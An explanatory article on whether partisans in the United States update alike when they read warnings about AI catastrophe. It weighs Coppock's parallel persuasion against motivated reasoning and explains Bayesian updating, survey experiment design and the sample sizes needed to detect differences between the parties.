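# Do Democrats and Republicans respond alike to information about AI risk? Parallel persuasion and partisan motivated reasoning

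## The question and the terms it uses

Persuasion in parallel and partisan motivated reasoning are two political science accounts of how people with different political loyalties respond to the same information. The first comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021), who argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that a persuasive message moves opposing groups the same way and by "about the same amount". According to the second, people process evidence to reach the conclusion that suits their party or political identity, so a Democrat and a Republican can draw different lessons from the same text. Much of the evidence concerns long-running disputes such as gun control, immigration and taxes. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because prominent scientists and company leaders have warned the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

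Suppose a Democrat and a Republican read the same short warning that AI could escape human control, and each rates their worry from 0 to 10 before and after. The Democrat goes from 6 to 7 and the Republican from 4 to 5. Both are one point more worried, so they are still two points apart. If the Republican had stayed at 4 or dropped to 3, the warning would have widened the gap.

### How a survey experiment works

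Two readers cannot settle the matter, because either might have changed their answer for an unrelated reason, such as a news story that morning. Researchers therefore use survey experiments, which *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation* (Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski, 2020) defines as experiments that deliver the treatment through a survey. The treatment is the thing whose effect the researchers want to know, here a warning about AI. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to a treatment group, which reads the warning, or a control group, which does not. Everyone then answers the same outcome question, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 10.

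Chance alone decides who reads the warning, so the two groups should be alike on average in age, education, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the warning is the cause. The average difference between the groups is the treatment effect, and the same difference calculated within one party is a subgroup effect. Researchers test whether persuasion is parallel by subtracting one party's effect from the other's, which gives the difference in effects.

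Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this design with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. One treatment group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

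Some researchers ask the outcome question both before and after the treatment. They can then compare how much people's answers changed in each group, which usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of respondents. They still need the control group, because answers can drift between interviews even when people have read nothing.

### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

A partisan, in this literature, is a survey respondent who identifies with a party, and many researchers include people who only lean towards one. The standard measure comes from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey series that began in 1952. *Clarification of "apolitical" codes in the party identification summary variable* (DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues, 2009) describes its two steps. Interviewers first ask whether people usually think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat,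 an independent "or what". Those who name a party then say whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and the rest say whether they feel "closer to the Republican or Democratic party". The answers form a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, with independents who lean to neither side in the middle. Online pollsters use similar questions. YouGov, for example, adds "not sure" and "something else" to the first question and then typically asks people who choose those answers which party they are closer to.

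The treatment of leaners matters because there are so many of them. In 2026, according to Pew Research Center, 15% of American adults leaned Republican and 19% leaned Democratic. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of adults called themselves independents in 2025, but only 10% of adults leaned to neither party. Pew counts leaners as partisans because their political views tend to be much closer to those of the party they lean towards than to those of independents who lean the other way. Leaving leaners out makes the groups smaller and the estimates less precise, but the people who remain have a more openly declared attachment to their party. If party loyalty distorts how people take in evidence, the distortion could well be larger among these people. Two experiments with identical texts could therefore report different results for "Republicans" partly because one counted leaners and the other did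 not.

### Arguments about catastrophe, and party cues

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced AI could kill very many people, end human control or cause human extinction. The best-known short example is a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The sentence does not explain how extinction would come about, so a reader who finds it persuasive is mostly relying on who signed it.

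This definition excludes warnings about job losses, biased decisions or deepfakes. The public seems to make a similar distinction. When Hoes and Gilardi analysed their participants' ratings statistically, they found that existential risks and immediate risks were distinct constructs. An experiment on algorithmic bias therefore gives at best indirect evidence about how partisans respond to talk of extinction.

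The 2023 statement is also an example of persuasive information, which Coppock defines as facts and arguments designed to move a target attitude in a particular direction. It is meant to increase concern about extinction. A party cue is a message about where a party or its leaders stand, and the direction of its effect depends on who receives it. When respondents learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less favourable. Coppock applies the parallel hypothesis only to persuasive information, not to party cues.

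Many messages contain both an argument and a party cue. If a Republican senator warns that AI could end human control, readers receive an argument and also learn something about where Republicans stand. If Republicans then change their views more than Democrats do, the experiment cannot show whether they weighed the argument differently or followed a member of their party. The strength of the cue is hard to predict, since *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) describes the influence of party cues as varying dramatically between contexts. In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not by itself do so.

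Outside experiments, arguments may normally come mixed with group cues. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a written discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Eunji Kim observed that most persuasive messages in today's media carry some kind of group cue. So even firm proof that arguments alone move both parties equally would not guarantee that the parties respond alike in ordinary political life.

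### The gap between the parties and the movement of each

Two parties can disagree widely about a policy and still respond to information in the same way. Coppock illustrates this with a graph that has a line for each group, with support for the policy on the vertical axis and exposure to information on the horizontal axis. The distance between the lines is the disagreement, and the slope is the effect of the information. The lines can start at very different heights and still have the same slope. A wide gap is not evidence that either side reasons badly, because it may come from years of party cues or from different news sources.

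An invented example shows how the two quantities can differ. Suppose 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in the control group say they are worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. The table gives four possible results among people who read a warning.

| Result | Worried Democrats | Worried Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
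| Control group (no warning) | 50% | 40% | – | – | 10 points |
| Equal shifts | 55% | 45% | +5 | +5 | 10 points |
| Unequal shifts, same direction | 58% | 43% | +8 | +3 | 15 points |
| Movement in one party only | 55% | 40% | +5 | 0 | 15 points |
| Backlash | 55% | 35% | +5 | −5 | 20 points |

Shifts of about five points are realistic, since Coppock gives that as the usual effect of an opinion article or video advertisement. Backlash, or backfire, is movement away from the position a message argues for. In the last row, for example, the warning leaves Republicans less worried than if they had never read it.

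The new gap always equals the old gap plus the difference in effects (the Democratic effect minus the Republican one). When both parties shift by the same amount, that difference is zero and a ten-point gap stays at ten points. The second and third results have the same difference in effects, five points, and the same final gap, although Republicans moved in only one of them. A study therefore has to report each party's effect separately. The average over everyone can mislead even more. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the backlash in the last row would give an overall effect of exactly zero, even though the warning moved both parties.

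### Which results fit which account

Coppock distinguishes two forms of the parallel hypothesis. In the strong form, the effect is identical in every group, so only equal shifts are compatible with it. Coppock concedes that this form is trivially easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will detect even a slight difference, say three points among Democrats and five among Republicans. A difference that small would rarely matter politically. In the weak form, no group moves against the information. Every row of the table except backlash fits the weak form.

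The phrase "about the same amount" falls between the two forms, and nobody has defined how large a difference it allows. John Sides, who also took part in the discussion with Coppock and colleagues, asked whether a message that moves Democrats two or three times as far as Republicans still counts as persuasion in parallel, or whether motivated reasoning is holding Republicans back. The invented shifts of eight and three points fall in that range. Sides added that it matters which party moves more. If Republicans had gained eight points and Democrats three, the gap in the example would have shrunk from ten points to five.

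Motivated reasoning is harder to define. Most versions of the theory hold that people want both to get the answer right (an accuracy goal) and to arrive at a preferred answer (a directional goal). Coppock treats backlash as a key implication of the theory. Andrew Little, who builds formal models of motivated reasoning, replied in the same discussion that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information but that backlash is hard to predict from it. Diana Mutz had understood the theory to imply that information has no effect, not necessarily that it causes backlash. On their view, motivated reasoning would typically produce unequal shifts between the parties or movement in only one. James Druckman noted that Coppock's experiments neither measured nor manipulated people's motives, so the absence of backlash in them cannot show that directional reasoning is absent.

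Backlash would refute even the weak form of the parallel hypothesis, and nearly equal shifts would count against motivated reasoning wherever the parties have a clear stake in the answer. The results in the middle of the table fit both the weak form and motivated reasoning, but they can also have causes unrelated to party loyalty. Diaz and colleagues describe two such causes. First, some respondents may have seen the message before the study, in which case seeing it again moves them less. If Democrats had read more about AI risk than Republicans had, they might shift less for that reason alone. Second, people with different experiences may interpret the same words differently, so they in effect receive different treatments. One reader might take a warning about AI as a case for regulation, and another as a complaint about technology companies.

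### Why AI is an informative case

Most partisans already know their side's position on an old issue, so it is difficult to separate their response to an argument from their response to years of cues. The parties are still working out where they stand on AI. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described President Trump in September 2026 as committed to building fast and regulating little, and Democrats in Congress as agreed on urgency but not on what to do. But some Republicans had voiced alarm. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, then the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had called for slower development. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that favours rapid adoption, describes two rival coalitions that each cross party lines. One includes the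 progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent supporter of Trump's movement.

Because the signals are so mixed, researchers have a better chance than usual of observing how partisans respond to the argument itself. But if neither party has a settled position on AI catastrophe, partisans have little to defend, so even someone who believes in motivated reasoning might expect both parties to shift equally. That limits what researchers can conclude. The present situation also may not last. Coppock notes that in the 1970s and 1980s, Republicans and Democrats held almost identical average opinions on when abortion should be legal, and they have since moved in opposite directions. If the same happens with AI, a warning that moved both parties equally in 2024 might no longer do so a few years later, when readers know which party is supposed to believe it.

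## What parallel persuasion and motivated reasoning each predict

Persuasion in parallel is a claim about how far opinions move. Coppock acknowledges that survey experiments can show that information changes attitudes but not why. Motivated reasoning is a theory about why they change, and researchers have to infer from it how far each party should move. The natural starting point for both is a reader who only wants to be right.

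### How far an unmotivated reader would move

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

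The prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is what they believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 2 means the evidence is twice as probable if the claim is true, a ratio of 1 means it doesn't bear on the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

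Suppose a Republican who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and a Democrat who puts it at 40% read the same warning, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 2. The Republican's odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The Democrat's go from 2:3 to 4:3, or about 57%. The Democrat moves 17 percentage points and the Republican 8, although they reasoned identically.

The difference comes from the percentage scale. Doubling the odds moves a belief furthest when it starts near the middle, and someone who starts at 90% would rise by only about five points. On a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), both readers move by the same amount. So identical reasoning predicts roughly equal shifts in percentage points when the parties start from similar places, but not in general. If they start at 20% and 25%, the same warning moves them to 33% and 40%, and few surveys could detect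 the difference between those shifts.

Readers can also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose both now start at 30%. The Democrat trusts the newspaper that printed the warning and gives the warning a ratio of 2, which raises the Democrat's belief to about 46%. The Republican thinks this newspaper would print frightening stories about AI whether or not they were true, and gives the warning a ratio of 1.2, which raises the Republican's belief to only about 34%. The shifts of 16 and 4 points differ because the Republican trusts the newspaper less, not because either reader wanted a particular answer.

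Coppock gives the extreme case of a climate sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that climate change is real, and who also thinks that scientists write whatever they like. The sceptic sees a 99% chance that a scientific report will conclude that the earth is warming if climate change is real, and a 98% chance if it is not. After reading a report with that conclusion, the sceptic raises the probability that climate change is real from 1% to 1.01%. This follows Bayes' rule exactly, though an observer would probably call it a refusal to listen.

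Even backlash can occur without motivated reasoning. Coppock imagines a conspiracy theorist who treats footage of a Moon rocket taking off as further proof that NASA faked the landing, because NASA would broadcast such footage as part of the hoax. Similarly, someone who believes that company leaders talk about extinction mainly to make ordinary software sound powerful would consider such talk more likely if AI is harmless, so hearing it should make them less worried. Bayes' rule does not restrict which likelihood ratios people may hold, so it is compatible with any pattern of belief change.

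Bayes' rule alone therefore does not imply the parallel hypothesis. The weak form holds only if no group gives persuasive information a likelihood ratio below 1. Shifts are about equal only if the groups also give it similar ratios and start at similar distances from the middle of the scale. Coppock concludes from the experiments that if people are Bayesians, they have broadly similar views of what counts as evidence.

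Two complications matter for AI. The first is that some messages report a number, such as experts putting the risk at 10%, rather than argue for a claim. In the usual Bayesian model for numbers, people take a weighted average of their own estimate and the reported one. With equal weights, a reader who starts at 4% rises to 7% and a reader who starts at 20% falls to 15%. They move in opposite directions, but both move toward the reported number. The second complication is that Bayes' rule applies to beliefs about what is true. In the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, Andrew Little asked how anyone could apply it to an attitude. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is a belief, but support for a pause in AI development also depends on what people value, so there is no correct shift in support to compare with the observed one.

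### What motivated reasoning adds

The psychologist Ziva Kunda defined a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of reasoning in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the usual starting point for the theory. Kunda divided motives into accuracy goals and directional goals. As Coppock summarises the argument, directional goals work through ordinary thinking by influencing which memories people search and which rules of inference they apply, so the reasoning can feel normal to the person doing it.

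Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science with a 2006 article, *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. Coppock describes the three biases on which their account rests:

- People rate evidence more harshly when it contradicts what they already think (biased assimilation).
- They spend more effort arguing against such evidence (disconfirmation bias).
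- They seek out sources likely to agree with them (confirmation bias).

Taber and Lodge argued that these biases together can push opposing sides further apart even when both have access to the same arguments. The third bias cannot operate in a survey experiment that assigns people a text to read. The other two concern how people judge an argument rather than whether it changes their views, so a Republican could call a warning about AI hysterical and still finish the survey slightly more worried.

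The legal scholar Dan Kahan traces the motive to group identity. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect that person's standing among friends and colleagues, so people have more reason to protect their place in the group than to be right. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. In essays for the Cultural Cognition Project, he compares politically motivated reasoning with a simple Bayesian model and says the motive changes the likelihood ratio, because people credit evidence according to how well it suits their group. On this account, identity shapes both what people already believe and how they treat new evidence. Someone with no settled opinion on a new issue such as AI could therefore still reason in a motivated way, provided they can tell which conclusion suits their side.

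### A formula with a motive in it

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, observes that most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words. It is hard to derive from them how far anyone should move, and a formula helps. A very simple one comes from Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*. A person takes the probability that the evidence supports for each possibility and multiplies it by a number that is larger the more they like believing in that possibility. (If *v* stands for how much they like it, the number is *e* to the power *v*.) They then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. For a claim that is either true or false, this adds one factor to Bayes' rule:

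posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

A factor of 1 means that the person has no preference about which answer is right, and a factor below 1 means that they would prefer the claim to be false. Little points out that the motive enters the formula the same way evidence does, so someone who dislikes a conclusion behaves as if they had seen extra evidence against it.

Suppose the available evidence would justify a 30% belief in catastrophe, but a Republican would rather not believe it and has a motive factor of one third. The motive lowers the odds from 3:7 to 1:7, a belief of 12.5%. The Republican then reads a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the motive stays the same, the odds double to 2:7 and the belief rises to about 22%. That is an increase of about 10 points, compared with 16 for someone who starts at 30% and has no motive. The motive keeps the belief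 lower and reduces the warning's effect in percentage points, but the warning still raises the belief.

### Why motives weaken information more often than they reverse it

The Republican in this example would become less worried only if the warning strengthened the motive by more than it strengthened the case for concern. The motive factor would have to fall from one third to below one sixth. At one eighth, the belief would end at about 10%, below where it started. A message could conceivably do this if it told Republicans that worrying about AI is what Democrats do. An argument without that signal gives them little reason to dislike the conclusion more than before.

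Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their model, people sometimes ignore or forget information, more often when it is unwelcome, but they do not distort it. Information therefore moves beliefs, on average, by its full Bayesian effect (in log-odds) multiplied by the probability that people take it in. Since a probability cannot be negative, the motive can reduce the effect to zero but cannot reverse it. Suppose everyone starts at 30%, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, and 80% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans take it in. Democrats would move by about 13 percentage points on average and Republicans by about 6.

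In *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022) find the same pattern in a model of elections. In their model, directional motives make voters with different preferences hold different beliefs, and also weaken the link between a politician's performance and voters' beliefs, an effect they call desensitisation.

These models make backlash a poor test of motivated reasoning. If both parties move towards a warning, that rules out only motives strong enough to reverse the warning's effect. A motive would more often appear as a smaller shift in one party, but a difference in priors or in trust would also produce that. Small shifts in both parties are even less informative, because people can update too little even when they have no political interest in the answer. Coppock recalls classic experiments in which people guessed which of two urns someone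 had drawn coloured balls from, and adjusted their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required.

A motive can distort a belief more when the question is more uncertain. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little 2019) models a person who looks for a conclusion that is plausible and pleasant. In the simplest version, the distortion equals the strength of the motive multiplied by the variance of the belief, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the person weighs the evidence. Someone who wants to believe that a bridge is safe cannot do so for long after it has collapsed. The probability of an AI catastrophe is far more uncertain, so even a weak preference could shift a person's estimate considerably. A message that reduces this uncertainty should therefore also reduce the distortion.

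### Why outcomes alone rarely settle the matter

The motivated Republican above started at 12.5% and ended at 22%. Another Republican with no motive might sincerely judge the risk to be 12.5% after years of hearing that fears about technology are overblown. The same warning would also take this person to 22%, so the two would give identical survey answers before and after it. Researchers call this problem observational equivalence, meaning that two different explanations predict the same data. Little and Nunnari conclude that nearly any design will fail to detect a motive that affects only the starting belief.

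Asking people how good the evidence is doesn't help much either. In Coppock's example, the climate sceptic now has to judge the quality of a study. The sceptic believes that only 5% of studies are good, that a good study would find warming 1% of the time, and that a bad one would find it 95% of the time. If the study finds warming, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is good at about 0.05%. If it finds no warming, the chance is 51%. Researchers call this pattern biased assimilation, and here it follows from the sceptic's other beliefs, without any wish to be right about the climate.

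Distrust is also ambiguous because it can itself result from motivated reasoning. In Little's model of related beliefs, a reader who likes a politician sees a newspaper report that the politician is corrupt. The reader has no feelings about the newspaper but concludes that it is biased, to keep a coherent view of the world. Similarly, a Republican who gives an AI warning a likelihood ratio of 1.2 could have wanted the warning to be wrong and then found fault with whoever issued it. The same ratio could also come from distrust that predates the warning and is unrelated to AI.

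Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this criticism to the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change its conclusion, so that half the participants read that it favours their side. In the other, they attribute the same text to a political ally or opponent. Both designs change more than motivation, because a new conclusion may fit better or worse with what participants already believe, and a new source may seem more or less reliable. If Republicans respond more to an AI warning from a Republican senator, the reason may be party loyalty or a belief that this senator is usually right.

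In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)*, Kahan adds that a failure to change one's mind is little proof of motivated reasoning. People may weigh contrary evidence properly and still keep their position because their prior was strong. They may also have heard the argument many times before, in which case they can reasonably give it a likelihood ratio of 1, treating it as no new evidence.

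Some political scientists have looked at whether beliefs converge in the long run. Readers with different priors who agree on what counts as evidence should eventually agree on the facts. If the two readers at 10% and 40% each saw five independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 2, they would end at 78% and 96%. The gap would grow from 30 points to 42 after the second warning, then shrink to less than 20 after the fifth. According to Coppock, Larry Bartels treated a lack of such convergence as a sign of partisan bias, and John Bullock replied that convergence is guaranteed only if the truth stays fixed. That condition is doubtful for AI, since the danger may change as systems become more capable and safeguards improve.

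### What would separate the two accounts

One solution is to give people information for which there is a correct response. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asks participants for their median estimate of a politically sensitive quantity, meaning the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them that the true value is higher or lower. To the participant, either message is as likely to come from a truthful source as from an untruthful one, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. Thaler finds that participants nevertheless trust the source more when its news is politically welcome, so something other than Bayesian updating must explain the difference. *Bayesian or biased?* likewise compares people's final beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark.

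Real arguments do not come with a known error rate, so nobody can say how much an essay on losing control of AI should change a responsible reader's mind. Paying participants for correct answers reduces partisan disagreement on some factual questions, but researchers cannot do this when the answer may not be known for decades.

Little and Nunnari used more realistic material and changed only the order in which people saw it. A Bayesian should reach the same conclusion from the same information in any order, but a motivated reader may not, because someone who already knows where their party stands can dismiss inconvenient arguments as they arrive. Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot propositions, each with politicians from both parties on both sides. Participants read a reason for or against the proposition, and learned which party's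 politicians supported it either before or after reading that reason.

An endorsement from their own party's politicians moved participants more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Participants also rated reasons that matched their existing views about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. Endorsements had no greater effect when participants saw them before the reasons, so there was no sign that party loyalty changed how people read the reasons. Many researchers would have taken the first two results alone as evidence of motivated reasoning.

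In a second study, Little and Nunnari told participants to argue for or against a proposition, and this time the order mattered. Among participants who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favour ended up about 7 points more likely to support the proposition than those who argued against it. The gap was almost 12 points among those who learned their side before reading.

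Like AI policy, the propositions were not associated with either party, so the result gives some reason to expect little partisan distortion when ordinary respondents read about AI risk. It also suggests that people who argue about AI for a living, such as campaigners and politicians, could be more prone to motivated reasoning than the public. However, the design cannot detect motives that shaped people's views before the study began.

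Another approach is to change the motive while holding everything else constant. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree this is necessary, but that no earlier study has done it cleanly. Applying this approach to AI raises the question of which motives are relevant.

### What each party might want to believe about AI

The directional goals are fairly clear for climate change, but there are at least four candidates for AI, and they do not all favor the same conclusion.

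**Distrust of regulation.** Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay use the term solution aversion for the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In their 2014 article *Solution Aversion*, Republicans were more sceptical of climate science when the text paired it with government regulation than with a free-market remedy. Liberals also were more inclined to play down violent home break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws.

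If solution aversion applies to AI, Republicans should resist a warning more when it ends with a call for federal licensing than when it ends with a call for private insurance or voluntary testing. A bare statement that AI could cause extinction might provoke little resistance in either party, unless readers think of a remedy themselves. Greater resistance to the licensing version would not establish solution aversion, however, because Republicans may also infer from a call for licensing that the author is probably a Democrat, and trust the warning less for that reason.

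**Distrust of technology companies.** Many people in both parties dislike large technology companies. Conservatives often suspect them of censorship, and progressives often object to their economic power. Both groups might welcome a warning that reckless companies are endangering everyone. But they could be less receptive when the companies themselves issue the warning, as in the 2023 extinction statement, because they may suspect a marketing exercise or an attempt to keep out competitors.

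**Rivalry with China.** People who believe that the United States must build advanced AI before China does have a reason to hope that moving fast is safe. Motivated reasoning predicts that they will resist a warning that ends in a call to slow down, especially if only American companies would have to. They could be more receptive to a warning about a dangerous Chinese system. Both parties include people who see China as the main threat, so this motive need not divide the parties. Any difference in the warnings' effects would depend on how many such people each party has.

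Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, argue that motivated reasoning is the best framework for understanding how parties influence public opinion. A loyal Republican who knows that President Trump wants to build AI quickly and regulate it little has a reason to reject talk of catastrophe, and a Democrat who opposes Trump has a reason to accept it. But a Republican who follows Senator Hawley has heard a different message from the same party. People who do not know where any politician stands on AI can hardly adopt a politician's position out of loyalty.

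The table shows what motivated reasoning would predict if only one of these motives were active and the parties had the same priors and trusted the source equally.

| Active motive | Example of a warning | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of regulation | Calls for federal licensing | Smaller shift | Full shift |
| Distrust of technology companies | Blames reckless companies | Larger shift | Larger shift |
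| Rivalry with China | Calls on the US to slow down | Smaller shift among China hawks | Smaller shift among China hawks |
| Loyalty to leaders | Contradicts President Trump | Smaller shift | Full or larger shift |
| None | States the risk and nothing else | Full shift | Full shift |

Only distrust of regulation and loyalty to leaders clearly predict that Democrats will move more. Distrust of technology companies could shift both parties by nearly the same amount, which an observer would probably count as support for parallel persuasion. The same person may also have several motives. A Republican who dislikes both regulation and Silicon Valley has a reason to reject a warning and a reason to accept it, and the two may cancel out.

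With so many possible motives, almost any result could be explained as motivated reasoning after the fact. The theory makes a testable prediction about AI only if researchers name the motive in advance. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning with a randomly assigned remedy, then asking how likely a catastrophe is. Solution aversion predicts that Republicans' answers will depend on the remedy, even though the remedy has no bearing on how dangerous AI would be without it.

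## How an experiment can tell equal from unequal shifts

All these predictions compare one party's shift with the other's, and an experiment measures each shift with some error. If the computer had assigned different people to read the warning, both estimates would have been slightly different. Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly how much an estimate would vary if they repeated the experiment with new people. They usually call an effect statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce an estimate that large less than 5% of the time.

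### Testing the difference itself

The standard error of the difference between the two parties' effects is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In one of Coppock's experiments, policy professionals read an opinion article in favour of a flat tax. The article moved Republicans by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.25, and Democrats by 0.29, with a standard error of 0.20. The difference is 0.23 with a standard error of 0.32, which is well within what chance would produce if the two effects were equal. The results therefore don't show that the article persuaded Republicans but not Democrats, even though only the Republican effect is statistically significant.

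Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn against this mistake. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists it among the reasons so many studies appear to find that an effect differs between groups. The opposite mistake is to treat two effects as equal because both are significant. Shifts of 12 and 4 points, each with a standard error of 2, are both significant, but so is the 8-point difference between them, which has a standard error of 2.8.

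Researchers usually test the difference with a regression, which fits one equation to everyone's answers:

answer = a + b × warning + c × Democrat + d × (warning × Democrat) + error

Here *warning* is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for the control group, and *Democrat* is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. The product of the two is 1 only for Democrats who read the warning. Suppose, as in one of the invented results above, that the warning raises the share of worried Democrats from 50% to 58% and of worried Republicans from 40% to 43%. The coefficients are then:

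- a = 40, the percentage of Republicans in the control group who are worried
- b = 3, the effect on Republicans
- c = 10, the gap between the parties in the control group
- d = 5, the effect on Democrats minus the effect on Republicans

Only d indicates whether the shifts are equal. The meaning of b depends on how researchers code the variables, so b is not always the effect on everyone. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) recommends values of −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. With that coding, b is the average effect across two equally large parties, here 5.5 points, and d is still 5.

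### How many people the test needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Suppose answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 1, half of the N participants read the warning, and the sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

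The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people, and its standard error is 2/√N. To detect an effect of 0.1, which Coppock considers typical, researchers need

N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.1)² = 3,136 people.

The difference in effects involves four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large, 4/√N. To detect a difference of 0.05, they need

N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.05)² = 50,176 people.

The second experiment has to be sixteen times as large because its standard error is twice as large and the quantity it estimates is half as large. Larger differences are much easier to detect. The average effect is 0.1 in every row of the table.

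| Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 50,176 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 12,544 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 3,136 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 1,394 |

In the last row, a case of backlash, about 1,400 people are enough to show that the parties respond differently, but not that Republicans move against the message. Showing that requires distinguishing the Republican effect of −0.05 from zero, which takes about 12,500 Republicans. In Coppock's example, opinion shifts three points among Democrats and five among Republicans. Detecting that difference would take about 78,000 people if roughly half of respondents hold the opinion in question.

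An experiment with 3,136 people would have only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Gelman points out that a significant result from such an experiment would also overestimate the difference, on average giving more than three times its true size. Here the estimate would be about 0.17, so the warning would seem to have moved one party by 0.185 and the other by only 0.015, although the real shifts were 0.125 and 0.075.

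Researchers need fewer people if they also ask the outcome question before the treatment. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample from about 50,000 to 18,000. Researchers need more people if the sample has unequal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If only a quarter of the partisans are Republicans, the required sample without that adjustment rises by a third, from about 50,000 to 67,000.

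Researchers who compare many groups, such as parties, age groups, religions and sexes, are also more likely to find a difference by chance. Correcting for this reduces statistical power, and *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) reports that subgroup tests generally have too little already. A party difference is therefore more convincing if the researchers said in advance that they would test for it.

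### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

With so little power, most experiments would find no significant difference between the parties even if there were a modest one, so a small, imprecise experiment could easily be mistaken for evidence of parallel persuasion. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, criticise researchers who treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups are alike. Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because they can reject exact equality over a trivial difference. Koletzko, Dette and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model*, say that exact equality is very unlikely in clinical trials, and two large political parties are hardly more likely to respond identically.

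An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data contradict it. In the simplest version, they calculate a 90% confidence interval (a range of values that fit the data reasonably well) and check that it lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. *Arguing for a Negligible Effect* (Rainey, 2014) recommends this use of 90% intervals to political scientists.

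The table applies a margin of 0.05 to four invented results.

| People | Estimated difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,136 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.13 | Inconclusive |
| 50,176 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Equal within the margin |
| 50,176 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | Unequal by more than the margin |
| 200,704 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.035 | Equal within the margin, although the difference is significant |

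A conventional test would find no significant difference in either of the first two rows. Only the second gives good evidence of parallel movement, because the first is compatible with a difference larger than the typical effect of a persuasive message.

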